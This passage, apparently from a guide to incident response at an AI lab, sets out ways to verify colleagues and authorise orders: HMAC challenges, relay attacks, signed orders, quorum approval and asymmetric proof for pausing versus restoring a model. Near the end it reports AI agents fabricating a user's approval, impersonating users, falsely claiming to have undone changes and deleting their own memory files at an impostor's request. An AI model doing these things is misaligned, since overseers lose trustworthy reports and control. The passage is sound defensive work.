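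The records also matter during the incident, since a responder who comes on shift at 06:00 has to know which orders were real. BlackBerry argues that a coordination system should keep the record automatically. A paper logbook, the older method, is cheaper and hard for an intruder to alter remotely. NIST recommended a bound one with numbered pages, written in ink and, wherever possible, kept by a second person while the first does the technical work. Nelson and colleagues still accept a paper logbook if the organisation protects it and limits who can read it. For the example call, the entry would need the time, the order, the number the engineer dialled and the name of whoever answered.

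## How can two colleagues prove who they are to each other?

The engineer in the example call has hung up and dialled a number from his printed list, and a woman has answered. He still needs evidence that she is the head of security, and she may want evidence that he is the engineer. Most ways of getting that evidence rely on something the two arranged before the incident, from a simple phone number to a cryptographic key. The simplest methods are the easiest to use at 02:10, but they fail against an impostor who has done some research.

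### Calling back

The engineer has just called the woman back, as SANS Institute (2025), a security training company, advises office workers to do when a caller asks for urgent action. He should now ask her what she wants him to do. If he asks a yes-or-no question about the reconnection, she could hurriedly say yes and confirm an order that someone has altered.

Calling a colleague on her known number requires only that an up-to-date list of numbers be prepared beforehand, and the call takes two or three minutes if she answers. It shows that the person speaking receives calls to her number, so an attacker can defeat the check with a stolen phone, a SIM swap or call forwarding.

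An impostor who phones an engineer with an order to restore access will give a reason not to hang up and call back, such as a nearly flat battery or a phone borrowed at a forensic firm's office. If the lab requires a callback for every such order, the engineer doesn't have to argue about it.

### Personal questions

Asking a personal question needs no preparation and takes less than a minute. It worked at Ferrari, but an intruder who has years of the head of security's email and chat may be able to look up the answer. With a language model to search those messages, the intruder might find it as quickly as the real head of security could remember it.

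The safest questions are about something the two people did together and never wrote about. Close colleagues have plenty of these memories, but an engineer who barely knows the head of security may have none.

Genuine colleagues also forget things. Suppose, using invented figures, that she would answer a question correctly 80% of the time, an impostor without the archive 5%, and an impostor with it 60%. A correct answer is then 16 times as likely from her as from an impostor without the archive, but only 1.3 times as likely as from one with it. In the second case, the answer is hardly better evidence than recognising her voice, and during an intrusion the engineer can't know whether an impostor has the archive.

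### A code word

Some families have started using code words without official advice. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services, describes one family that did so after fraudsters called older people the family knew and used AI voices to fake family emergencies. The SANS Institute recommends a code word for urgent communications.

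Two colleagues should agree on a code word in person and keep it out of email and chat. When one of them later makes a consequential request, the other asks for the word. The person receiving the request should never say it first, since an impostor can call and ask for it "to make sure it's you".

Saying an agreed word takes a few seconds, but anyone who overhears it can use it. The listener might be a stranger on a conference call, a meeting transcriber or the impostor. So the colleagues should use each word only once and agree on a new one when they next meet, which could be days after the incident.

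A word that a whole team shares is weaker still. If each of 40 responders has a 1% chance of having leaked it, the chance that at least one has leaked it is 33%. The word also does not show which of the 40 is speaking, so an insider could use it to pose as any of the others.

Software can check a shared secret without revealing it. *Cryptocat* (2013), a paper about an encrypted chat program, describes a protocol in which both people enter the secret and learn only whether their entries match. An impostor who guesses wrong can rule out only that one guess. But both people need compatible software, and the method does not work for a word spoken over the phone.

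### A printed list of one-time codes

A numbered list of random codes protects against eavesdropping. The engineer and the head of security each hold a copy. One asks for the code on line 31, the other reads it out, and both cross it off. An eavesdropper learns only a code that neither of them will accept again. If each code has six random digits, an impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the right one.

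The exchange takes about half a minute if both people have their sheets, but preparing the sheets is more work. Each pair needs its own list, so *n* people need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lists, or 190 for 20 responders. People leave sheets at the office or forget to cross off a line, and an impostor may have photographed a sheet.

The printed codes also aren't tied to a particular request, so a code given for one purpose can be used for another. If the head of security reads out line 31 to someone who says he is checking her identity for a password reset, he could use it to have the machines reconnected. German banks had a similar problem when they gave customers printed lists of codes for approving payments, and criminals set up fake websites to collect them. Since September 2019, European rules have required banks to tie the code for an online payment to the amount and the payee.

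### A computed challenge and response

In a challenge and response, one side sends a fresh question that only the genuine other side can answer. The engineer and the head of security can do this with a calculation called HMAC and a secret key that their devices share.

HMAC builds on a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text changes the whole string unpredictably. HMAC mixes the secret key into this calculation twice, which prevents some attacks that would work if it only put the key in front of the text. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and get the same result, but nobody can predict the result without the key or work out the key from the result.

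For two colleagues, the calculation would be:

reply = last six digits of HMAC(shared key, fresh random number + name of asker + name of answerer + purpose)

Here is how the engineer might use it:

1. His device picks a random number, 48213907, and he reads it out.
2. He selects himself as the asker, the head of security as the answerer, and "reconnect machine group 7" as the purpose. She makes the same selections on her device and types in the number.
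3. Both devices calculate the HMAC and treat part of the result as a number, say 1,357,872,921. The last six digits are 872921.
4. She reads out 872921, and he checks that his screen shows the same.

The digits are invented, but *OCRA* (M'Raihi, Rydell and colleagues, 2011) gives real test values for a similar scheme designed mainly for logging in to servers. With one test key, the challenge 11111111 produces the reply 243178, and 22222222 produces 653583. Overhearing the first exchange would not help someone answer the second challenge.

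An impostor without the key has a one in a million chance of guessing the right reply on each try. If the lab allows three tries per call and the impostor calls all 20 responders, the chance of at least one success is about 60 in a million. Reusing an old reply works only if the same challenge comes up again for the same people and purpose. If each challenge is eight random digits, the chance that a new one matches any of 100 recorded challenges is at most one in a million.

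The exchange takes perhaps a minute. If the head of security also wants to verify the engineer, she sends her own challenge. In the two-way version by M'Raihi and colleagues, each side's calculation includes both challenges, in opposite orders. Without the opposite orders, an impostor could send the engineer's own challenge back to him, wait for his answer, and return it as their own. Including the names of the asker and answerer in fixed positions in the calculation also prevents this.

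Colleagues should choose the purpose from a menu instead of typing it, because "group 7" and "group seven" would produce completely different replies and cause a false refusal. The app must also work with a screen reader so that a blind responder can use it.

This requires putting a key on both devices in advance, preferably in person. An app that stores 19 keys, one for each of the other responders, is more convenient than 19 sheets of paper. But an intruder who controls the device can calculate valid replies, and so could an AI model that has found the key on a laptop. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant hardware or a secure app. For an AI lab, it makes sense to keep the keys on a device that the lab's models and ordinary administrators can't reach.

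Phones could also do the exchange without anyone reading out digits. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) hid a challenge and an HMAC reply in the call's audio, as changes too faint to disturb the conversation. In simulated phone calls, with up to three attempts at each step, the check succeeded 99.2% of the time on clean audio and at least 95% of the time with common distortions. It accepted no caller who lacked the key.

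The check took 63 seconds on average because the sound carries only 25 hidden bits per second. With error correction, the challenge and the reply are each 511 bits long and take about 20 seconds to send. People reading digits aloud could finish about as quickly, but the hidden reply is longer, which makes it practically impossible to guess.

The reply in Rabhi and colleagues' system covers a random challenge and a session number, but not the purpose of the call. It doesn't state names, but the key identifies both people because each pair has its own. The researchers also assume that no attacker can take over a call in progress. The engineer would therefore learn that the head of security's phone had been on the line, but not whether she wanted the machines reconnected.

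### The relay attack

An impostor without the key can pass a challenge by getting the genuine person to answer it. *Complexity of distance fraud attacks in graph-based distance bounding* (2014) retells a chess puzzle that the mathematician John Conway used to describe this idea in 1976. A girl plays two grandmasters by post, taking white against one and black against the other. She sends each grandmaster's moves to the other, so she either wins one game or draws both, even if she knows nothing about chess.

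Against the engineer, a relay attack would go like this:

1. The impostor rings the engineer, posing as the head of security, and asks him to reconnect the machines.
2. The engineer reads out a challenge.
3. On another line, the impostor asks the real head of security to answer that challenge, under some pretext.
4. She works out the correct reply and reads it out.
5. The impostor repeats it to the engineer, who accepts it.

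This attack succeeds if the reply depends only on the key and the random number. Adding the names and purpose makes it much harder. If the impostor tells the head of security that he is from the help desk and needs to verify her for a password reset, she selects those options, and her device produces a reply that does not match the one on the engineer's screen. If he pretends to be the engineer and asks for a status update, the reply still doesn't match, because the purpose is different. To get the right reply, he has to persuade her to select "reconnect machine group 7", so she learns what someone is about to do.

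Abadi and Needham, in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, advise designers to name people explicitly in a message whenever its meaning depends on who they are. One published protocol broke this rule. It let a person send a colleague a signed message containing a secret key for their conversation, but the signed part did not name the colleague. The colleague could therefore forward the signed part to a third person and impersonate the sender.

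Including the names and purpose does not help if the head of security selects whatever the caller tells her to without reading it. A vague purpose such as "incident response" would fit almost any order, and even a precise one leaves details open. If the menu entry names the machine group but not where the data should go, an impostor could relay a genuine conversation and change only the address of the forensic firm's server. If someone has already deceived her, as the fraudsters deceived Fideuram's chairman, and she believes the machines should go back online, she will deliberately select the purpose that matches the order.

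She might also be helping the impostor. Cryptographers call this "terrorist fraud", according to *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014), and the usual defences against relays need extra measures to stop it. Checking her identity can't help the engineer, because she really is taking part. Only a rule requiring someone else's approval would stop her.

According to *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015), the most popular technical defence against relays is to measure how quickly the reply arrives, which limits how far away the answering device can be. This works for car keys and contactless cards, which should be within a few metres. It doesn't help the engineer, because the real head of security may be on another continent and takes several seconds to read out six digits.

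### Encrypted calls with a string to read aloud

Some encrypted calling apps show both people a short string and ask them to compare it aloud. *ZRTP* (Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas, 2011, RFC 6189) describes one such system.

At the start of a call, the two phones exchange values from which both can calculate the same secret encryption key. Someone who only listens can't calculate it. But an attacker who controls the connection could set up one key with the engineer's phone and another with the head of security's, then decrypt and pass on everything the two said. To expose this, each phone derives a short string from the exchange, and the callers read their strings to each other. If there is an attacker in the middle, the strings will almost certainly differ.

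A 16-bit string gives the attacker a 1 in 65,536 chance of a match. The string can be this short because one phone has to commit to its value, by sending a hash of it, before it sees the other phone's value. The attacker must also commit before he knows which strings will result, so he gets only one guess instead of trying millions of values until the two strings match.

*Exchanging Keys with Authentication and Identity Protection for Secure Voice Communication* (2022) reports an automated proof that, in a related protocol, comparing strings aloud protects a call as well as digital signatures do. The proof assumes the two people can identify each other by voice. Voice cloning undermines that assumption because an attacker in the middle can imitate each caller's voice and read the other caller the string they expect.

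Zimmermann and colleagues anticipated this objection and thought such an attack would be hard to carry out. The attacker would not know when the callers would read out the string or which of them would read it. On a video call, the faked voice would also have to match the speaker's lips. They argued that the callers would not need to know each other's voices, as long as they noticed if the voice reading the string differed from the voice in the rest of the call.

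Experiments soon weakened these arguments. Shirvanian and Saxena (2014), in *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, built software that detected the spoken string and replaced it. For strings of digits, the software added no delay if it processed at least three seconds of speech at a time. The researchers then asked 30 people whether recordings came from a speaker they had just heard. Participants accepted the real speaker 55% of the time, a computer imitation 51%, a string spliced together from the speaker's own recorded words 78%, and a different person's voice only 18%. When the researchers replaced the spoken string in a video, only two participants noticed that the lips did not match.

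The study was small, and most participants were not native English speakers. The real recordings also had different background noise from the samples, which may explain why people rejected so many of them. But the study used speech software from 2014, and live voice conversion can now imitate a colleague for the whole call, so there is no change of voice to notice.

People also make mistakes when comparing the strings. In a larger experiment, Shirvanian and Saxena (*On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones*, 2015) had 128 people check strings over internet calls, which took less than five seconds each time. They missed 25% to 50% of the attacks, which included mismatched strings and imitated voices, and accepted only about 75% of genuine calls. Even the lower failure rate is about 16,000 times the theoretical 1 in 65,536. People did worse with four words than with two because they made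 more errors comparing them, although longer strings should be safer in theory.

The strings would not help in the example call even if nobody could clone a voice. They reveal an attacker between two phones, but they still match if the impostor is the person at the other end.

Another ZRTP feature is more useful to a lab. Each phone saves secret material from one call and mixes it into the next. If two colleagues have compared a string once with no attacker present, later calls between the same phones are protected without another comparison. An attacker who steals the saved material can use it only on the next call, after which the phones replace it. Two responders could therefore make their first call in the same room, where neither has to judge a voice over the phone.

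### Safety numbers compared in person

Safety numbers in Signal work on the same principle. Each account has a long-term key, and the app combines two people's keys into a 60-digit number that should be identical on both phones. The two people compare the number, or scan a code, when they meet. As long as Signal doesn't warn that the number has changed, the engineer knows that a message comes from the account key he checked. The number is much longer than a ZRTP string because an attacker could defeat a short number by generating keys in advance until one produced a match.

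Two people can also compare the number over the phone, but voices can be faked. *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (2017) points out that an attacker with recordings of someone saying certain digits could alter part of a code as that person reads it out.

Comparing in person takes about a minute per pair. Twenty responders in one room need 19 rounds to pair everyone with everyone else, so a lab could do it in half an hour at a team meeting. During an incident, responders can check with a glance at the screen.

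A safety number changes when someone reinstalls the app or sets up a new phone without transferring the account, and people get used to dismissing the warning that it has changed. After a suspected break-in, several responders may replace their phones on the same day. They should still treat each warning as a failed check until they have confirmed the colleague's identity in person or by another method. A safety number also doesn't identify who is using the account, so someone who steals the head of security's unlocked phone or links a computer to her account can write as her without changing the number.

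### Hardware security keys

A hardware security key is very good at proving a person's identity to a website. When the head of security registers her key with a site, the key creates a secret that works only for that site's address. To log in, she touches the key, and it signs a fresh challenge together with the address. If she lands on a fake site and an attacker relays her signature to the real one, the real site rejects it because it contains the wrong address. The same attack works against codes people type in.

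The engineer is not a website, though, and has no way to check her signature over the phone. Two people with hardware keys need a meeting point that both trust, such as a simple web page that the lab runs for this purpose:

1. Both open the page from a saved bookmark and log in with their keys.
2. The page shows each of them the other's name, the purpose of the call and a fresh six-digit number.
3. She reads out the first three digits and he reads out the last three.
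4. Both confirm on the page that the digits match.

Reading the number aloud shows the engineer that he is talking to the head of security, not just that she has logged in. The page must state the purpose for the same reason the HMAC reply must. Otherwise, an impostor might persuade her to log in and read him the number.

The exchange takes a minute or two. Setting it up takes longer, because the lab has to register everyone's keys and host the page separately from its identity provider and from any machine its models can reach. An intruder who controls the page can display any name, and one who has compromised the head of security's laptop may be able to use her session after she logs in. The check would also fail if the help desk re-registered keys carelessly.

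Some hardware keys can also store a secret and calculate an HMAC, so a lab could use them for challenge and response without a meeting point. Each person would still need software to enter the challenge and display the digits.

### Duress, lost devices and vouching

The head of security could pass any of these checks even if someone is threatening her. A duress signal lets her alert the engineer without that person noticing. The simplest signal is a harmless phrase, such as "give my regards to the night team". It must sound natural and be rare enough that nobody says it by accident.

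The HMAC method could include a duress signal. M'Raihi and colleagues allow a PIN as an additional input, so a lab could give each responder a second PIN to use under threat. The second PIN would produce a different six-digit reply, which the engineer's device would treat as a call for help. An impostor's chance of guessing an accepted reply would rise to two in a million, but one of the two accepted replies would raise the alarm.

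The lab also has to decide in advance what the engineer does after hearing a duress signal. He might say the reconnection has started and will take ten minutes, but leave the machines disconnected and call building security from another phone. Duress signals don't protect against deception, because someone who has been fooled has no reason to use one.

Lost devices are a more common problem. A real colleague might lose their phone during an incident, but an impostor could also use a lost phone as an excuse. The engineer should treat anyone who says they've lost their phone as unverified, however plausible it sounds. If each pair of colleagues has its own key, the others only need to delete the keys they shared with the person who lost the device, whereas a secret shared by the whole team has to be replaced for everyone. The lab can keep sealed spare devices at its offices and hand them over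 only in person.

In ZRTP, too, a mismatch between the secrets saved on two phones means either that someone is attacking the call or that one phone has lost its data. Zimmermann and his coauthors tell the callers to compare strings aloud again, but voice cloning has made that a poor way to find out which happened. Colleagues who can't meet will need someone else to vouch for them.

Suppose the head of security has lost her device but is at the office with her deputy. The engineer calls the deputy, verifies him with a challenge and asks whether he can vouch for her. The deputy hands her the phone, or reads her a number the engineer has just made up and listens as she repeats it on the other line. This takes about five minutes and requires only that the engineer and the deputy have set up a method in advance.

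When a deputy vouches for a colleague to an engineer, he should say how he knows it is her. "She is standing next to me" is strong evidence, "I spoke to her an hour ago" is weak evidence, and "it sounded like her" is almost no evidence. A lab should also refuse secondhand vouching, because the engineer can't check what the deputy's source saw. The engineer has to pick the voucher himself, because an AI could vouch for itself from a second account, as one agent did for its own code in AISI's tests.

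Anyone who vouches for a colleague must also name that colleague and the purpose. Abadi and Needham discuss a protocol in which a trusted server checked people's replies to challenges but did not identify whose reply it had checked. An attacker could start one conversation under his own name and another under someone else's, then use the server's approval of the first to pass the check in the second. On a busy incident call, "yes, she's fine" could cause the same confusion if two women are waiting to be verified.

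### Choosing a method

Methods work best together when they fail for different reasons. A SIM swap defeats a callback but does not reveal an HMAC key, so the engineer should call the head of security back and then send her a challenge. A thief with her unlocked phone could pass both checks if the key is on that phone, so she should keep the key on a separate device. If the engineer can't complete the checks by 02:30, the machines stay disconnected.

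The times in the table are rough estimates and assume that people answer and have their devices with them.

| Method | Set up beforehand | Time during the incident | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback | Current list of numbers | 2–3 minutes | SIM swap, call forwarding, stolen phone |
| Personal question | Nothing | Under a minute | Impostor who has read the mail and chat; forgetfulness |
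| Code word | Word agreed in person | Seconds | Anyone who has overheard it |
| Printed one-time codes | A sheet for each pair | Half a minute | Copied sheet; relay attack |
| HMAC challenge and response | A key for each pair, on secure devices | About a minute | Stolen key or device; relay if the answerer does not check the purpose |
| String read aloud on an encrypted call | Compatible app | Seconds | Voice clone; impostor at the other end; careless comparison |
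| Safety number compared in person | One meeting for each pair | A glance at the screen | Stolen unlocked phone; linked computer; ignored warning |
| Hardware keys with a meeting point | Registered keys and a separately hosted page | 1–2 minutes | Intruder on the page or laptop; careless re-registration |
| Vouching by a colleague | A method for verifying the voucher | About 5 minutes | Deceived or dishonest voucher |

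## How can a team tell that an instruction is genuine and authorised?

Suppose the engineer in the example call has rung the head of security back, sent her a challenge and heard the right reply. He knows who he is talking to, but he may still need to refuse her order to reconnect the machines. Someone may have deceived or threatened her, or given her a forged order to pass on, or she may no longer have authority over the incident.

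A signed order exposes forgery and makes lapsed authority easier to spot. Deception and threats call for a second person.

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The head of security keeps the private key on her own device, and the lab gives the matching public key to everyone. To sign an order, her device hashes the text and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the text and her key. If someone changes "disconnect" to "reconnect", the check fails, and nobody can make a valid signature for the altered text without the private key.

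With HMAC, two colleagues share a key and either could have calculated a given reply, so a responder who starts at 06:00 can't use a log of replies to prove who gave the order. A signature from the head of security can prove that she gave it, because only she could have made that signature. Signatures also need fewer keys. A team of 20 responders needs 20 key pairs, compared with 190 shared keys for HMAC.

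A valid signature proves that the signer's key signed the exact words of the instruction, but the signer may not have read them. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, a study of how people approve the actions of AI agents, point out that the usual signing devices do not display what they sign. The signer has to trust whatever page is on the screen.

### What a signed order must contain

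The instruction "Please reconnect the group" would be nearly useless even with a valid signature, because an intruder could reuse it next week for another group. Each field in the table prevents a particular misuse.

| Field | Example | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Restore outbound access to the forensic firm's server only | Turning a narrow permission into a broad one |
| Target | Machine group 7 | Applying a real order to other machines |
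| Issuer | Head of security, by name and role | Presenting one person's order as another's |
| Time | Issued 02:08 | Passing off an old decision as a response to the latest facts |
| Expiry | Void after 02:40 | Holding back a real order and delivering it when it will do harm |
| Serial number | 0417 | Using an order twice before it expires |

If each issuer numbers orders in sequence, the serial numbers also help engineers notice missing orders. An engineer who receives 0415 and then 0417 knows that 0416 is missing, perhaps because someone blocked it.

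The receiving system must remember which numbers it has already accepted, but restoring the system to an earlier state can erase that record. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks for building AI agents. In five, a single-use approval worked again after the system was rolled back. Responders often restore systems from backups, so a lab should keep its list of used numbers somewhere that a restoration won't overwrite.

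A sender can also falsify the time field. If the head of security lost her authority at midnight, she could still sign an order at 02:08 and date it 23:50. The engineer's software should therefore check whether she still has authority when the order arrives. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a similar check for business transactions, in which software compares each request with a current record of who may do what, then issues a single-use credential.

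### The example call with signed orders

With such a system, the engineer would answer the 02:10 message by asking for a signed order. An intruder who controls only the head of security's chat account can't produce one. If the intruder edits one of her real orders to cover the whole group instead of one logging machine, the signature no longer matches. Reusing last month's order fails because it has expired. If she is no longer on the incident, her signature is valid but the authority check fails, and the engineer can tell her so without accusing her of anything.

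If someone has deceived her, the order still passes every check, because she will fill in the fields correctly and sign. An intruder who controls her signing screen could get the same result without lying to her.

### How much does a second approver help?

Quorum approval requires a set number of people from a named group to consent to an action. It protects against one member being deceived, coerced or dishonest, because whoever is behind the request must also persuade someone else.

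Suppose two approvers each have a 0.1 chance of being deceived, independently of each other. The chance that both are deceived is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a tenth of the chance with one approver.

Now suppose both read the same incident summary, and there is a 0.05 chance that it contains a lie good enough to deceive them both. Otherwise they err independently as before:

chance that both are deceived = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

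The shared summary makes a forged order six times as likely to succeed. Adding a third approver who reads the same summary would reduce that probability only to about 0.051. Keeping two approvers but cutting the chance of a shared deception from 0.05 to 0.01 would reduce it to about 0.02, so giving approvers separate evidence helps more here than adding a third approver.

Thieves stole $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025, even though the transfer needed three signatures, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. They had tricked a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the outside platform on which Bybit's staff signed transfers, and used his access to alter the signing page, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. All three signers thought they were approving routine transactions, but they were handing over control of the wallet.

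Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) stresses that all the signers used the same compromised page. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, after someone signed the altered transaction, the page restored the original details before sharing them with the other signers. Requiring three genuine signers with genuine keys therefore gave little more protection than requiring one.

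The second approver could check the engineer's order against evidence separate from the head of security's account and the incident summary. He could ring the forensic firm on the number in its contract and ask what it needs, or ask the engineer who disconnected the machines why she did so. He should also read the order on a different device, running different software if possible.

The size of the group also matters. The next table again uses a 0.1 chance of deceiving each approver and a 0.05 chance of deceiving everyone at once. It also assumes that each approver has an 80% chance of answering in time at night, and that an impostor can try every member of the group. All these figures are invented.

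| Rule | Forged order passes, independent errors | Forged order passes, shared briefing | Genuine order passes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Both of two | 1% | 6% | 64% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 7.7% | 90% |
| Any two of five | 8.1% | 12.7% | 99% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 5.8% | 94% |

Requiring approval from any two of five people is barely safer than requiring one approver, because an impostor can keep asking until two people agree. A lab can prevent this by letting a single refusal freeze the order until someone finds out the reason for it.

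Even the 0.1 may be optimistic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an AI agent that asked permission for its commands. Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If two approvers each had a 13.6% chance of catching such a command and erred independently, both would miss it 75% of the time.

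These testers were not responders protecting their own lab, and Anthropic was making the case for automated checks, so the figures don't apply directly to a real incident, though the decline with repetition probably does. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent presents but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. People seem to check more carefully when a request is unusual and substantial, which is a reason to reserve quorum approval for the few orders that warrant it.

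### What nuclear command does

The United States has spent decades on a more extreme version of this problem in controlling its nuclear weapons. Only the president may order their use. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee emphasised at a hearing in 2017 that generals, admirals and the defense secretary have no authority to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes an emergency conference between the president, the defense secretary and military commanders if sensors detect a possible attack. The secretary and commanders can advise the president, but they must then transmit and carry out the president's order.

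To order a nuclear launch, the US president proves who he is with codes on a card he carries. A military aide stays near him with a briefcase that, according to the reference site PolicyRisk, holds authentication codes and pre-formatted messages for the forces. Below the president, a two-person rule prevents anyone from using a weapon alone. Launch crews, for example, need two officers to act together, and they check the codes in a message against codes they already hold.

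A lab could borrow the fixed format. A crew that expects certain fields in a certain order doesn't have to interpret a hurried paragraph, and that predictability would also help an engineer who has just woken up. The system also shows that strong authentication can be quick if people prepare the codes and practise beforehand.

Another Congressional Research Service primer, on nuclear communications, describes the warning system's use of "dual phenomenology", which means confirming an attack with two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. A fault that causes a false reading on radar is unlikely to cause the same error in an infrared sensor. At a lab, it would be similarly hard to use one trick to falsify both the record of traffic at the network's edge and the account of someone who was there.

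The two-person rule is less useful to a lab than its fame suggests. It stops a rogue officer from launching a weapon, but it doesn't give anyone a second vote on the president's decision. If someone deceived the president into ordering a launch, the codes would match and both officers would turn their keys. If a lab copied this arrangement, reconnecting the machines would take two engineers, but a deceived head of security could still order it alone. To prevent that, the lab would need a second person to approve the decision to reconnect.

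Launch crews also train for a short list of orders on dedicated equipment, whereas a lab's responders may have to judge whether an order nobody foresaw makes sense. If no valid order reaches a missile crew, the missiles stay where they are, which is nearly always safe. But when a model is copying itself to outside servers, waiting for a valid order could be the worst choice.

Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025 requires that the use of AI not undermine the authentication of command communications, and that carrying out a president's nuclear decision take "positive human action". A lab could apply both rules when restoring a model's access.

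### Should stopping need less proof than restoring?

The engineer should obey an order if the expected harm of refusing is greater than the expected harm of obeying. This gives a minimum level of confidence:

confidence needed = harm of wrongly obeying ÷ (harm of wrongly obeying + harm of wrongly refusing)

Suppose that wrongly pausing a model does one unit of harm, a night's lost work, and wrongly leaving it running does 100. The engineer should pause it if he is more than 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%, sure that the order is right. If wrongly restoring its network access does 100 units of harm and wrongly refusing does one, he needs to be about 99% sure before restoring it. A callback that shifts even odds to 50 to 1, as in the earlier example of the forensic firm, leaves him 98% sure, just below that threshold.

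A strict rule for authorising a stop would also help an attacker who can block messages. If a pause needed two signatures, the attacker could keep the model running by disabling one approver's phone.

Anthropic has built a similar asymmetry into the software that checks its coding agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick filter errs on the side of blocking and wrongly stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reviews whatever the filter stopped, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. A wrong block usually leads to just one retry. The commands the software blocks by default include those that disable logging or otherwise make a system harder to monitor.

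The main objection is that a forged stop order is itself an attack. In August 2023, someone stopped about 20 Polish trains by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal. The signal had no encryption or authentication, so anyone with about $30 of radio equipment could send it, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Schneier's *Hacking Trains*. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, over later stops that weekend.

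The railway had made it easy for anyone to stop a train, which is sensible if a tree has fallen on the line. Hackaday's *Polish Railways Fall Victim To Cheap Radio Attack* (2023) reports that the forged signals caused disruption but no major safety risk, and that trains were running again within hours. This is roughly consistent with the case for making stops easy. But a lab might depend on the system it stops, so a forged order could halt the software that watches for intruders, or interrupt a security team's analysis just as it identifies the culprit.

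A stop order can also hide more harmful instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had 20 researchers try to mislead AI agents over two weeks. One researcher took the display name of an agent's owner. The agent detected this in the original channel, where it could see that the account's permanent identifier had not changed. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the researcher as its owner. It prepared to shut itself down, but it also let the impostor reassign administrative access and deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, which would have been evidence during an incident.

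A lab can limit the damage from forged stop instructions by defining a stop narrowly. Staff would accept less than full proof only for a reversible hold, which pauses a run or cuts a connection but preserves the model's state and all logs. Deleting anything or switching off a monitor would need full proof, even if the sender calls it an emergency stop. A hold should also cover the smallest useful target, so that one forged message can't halt the whole lab.

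Time limits also help, but it is safer to limit the time for a decision than the length of the pause. If a paused model resumed after 30 minutes unless someone confirmed the pause, an attacker would only have to block the confirmation. Instead, after 30 minutes without a signed confirmation, the system pages the next people on the list, and the model stays paused until someone with authority releases it. If an impostor used forged instructions to trigger one pause a week and responders cleared each in half an hour, the affected group of machines would lose 26 hours a year.

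Repeated forgeries could do more harm by teaching staff to release holds without checking them. After an account sends two false holds, the team should block it from sending more until someone has spoken to its owner. Other accounts should still be able to send holds.

The next table applies this reasoning to an AI lab. It is an inference from the costs above, not an established standard.

| Order | Proof needed | If the proof doesn't arrive |
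|---|---|---|
| Pause a run or disconnect machines, preserving everything | A request from any responder, or an automatic alert | The hold stands until someone with authority decides |
| Restore network access | Signed orders from the incident commander and an approver with separate evidence | The machines stay disconnected |
| Move model weights | Signed orders from three of five named people | The weights stay where they are |
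| Turn off monitoring | Two signed orders, with a substitute monitor already running | Monitoring continues |
| Delete a model, its logs or its data | The same as for moving weights | Nothing is deleted |

The harm from a pause varies between labs and between machines. If a pause would cut off a hospital that relies on the model and do 20 units of harm instead of one, the confidence needed rises from 1% to about 17%. A lab should make these estimates before an incident, because an engineer who takes a call during one will tend to give more weight to whichever harm the caller has just described.

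### When an AI agent carries the order

In one version of the example call, the head of security's AI assistant phones the engineer with an order she really gave. He still should not act on the assistant's word, because an agent's report that a person approved something is not that person's approval, even if the agent is usually honest.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case from inside the company in which the model needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something. It passed the check with a quotation the user had never written. In another case, a second agent refused a task because it had no direct order from a person. The model then started a new agent and, writing in the first person, claimed to be the user. An automated check blocked that attempt.

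Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task each time. At a lab whose agents produce a million responses a day, that rate would still mean up to 100 cases a day. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures by coding assistants, includes an agent that repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised change when it had not. During an incident, a false report that a system has been disconnected could be as harmful as a false approval.

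An approval can also become distorted without any false statement. When one agent hands a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's words would normally appear, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic's software therefore checks the task at the handover, while it is still clear that an agent chose it. It also ignores the agent's own explanations, which could otherwise lead to a bad decision.

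That software still missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but treated a real approval as covering the action when it did not. For example, a person had agreed to "clean up" some work but not to overwrite its history. An engineer who hears that the head of security "approved the forensic work" could make the same mistake.

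Researchers and standards bodies are working on how an agent can show whom it acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that let others verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which person it represents and what that person has permitted. Diagrid's *Agent identity on behalf of delegation* explains that an existing internet standard, RFC 8693, distinguishes impersonation credentials, which name only the person, from delegation credentials, which name both the person and the agent. With a delegation credential, the engineer would at least know that he was talking to a program.

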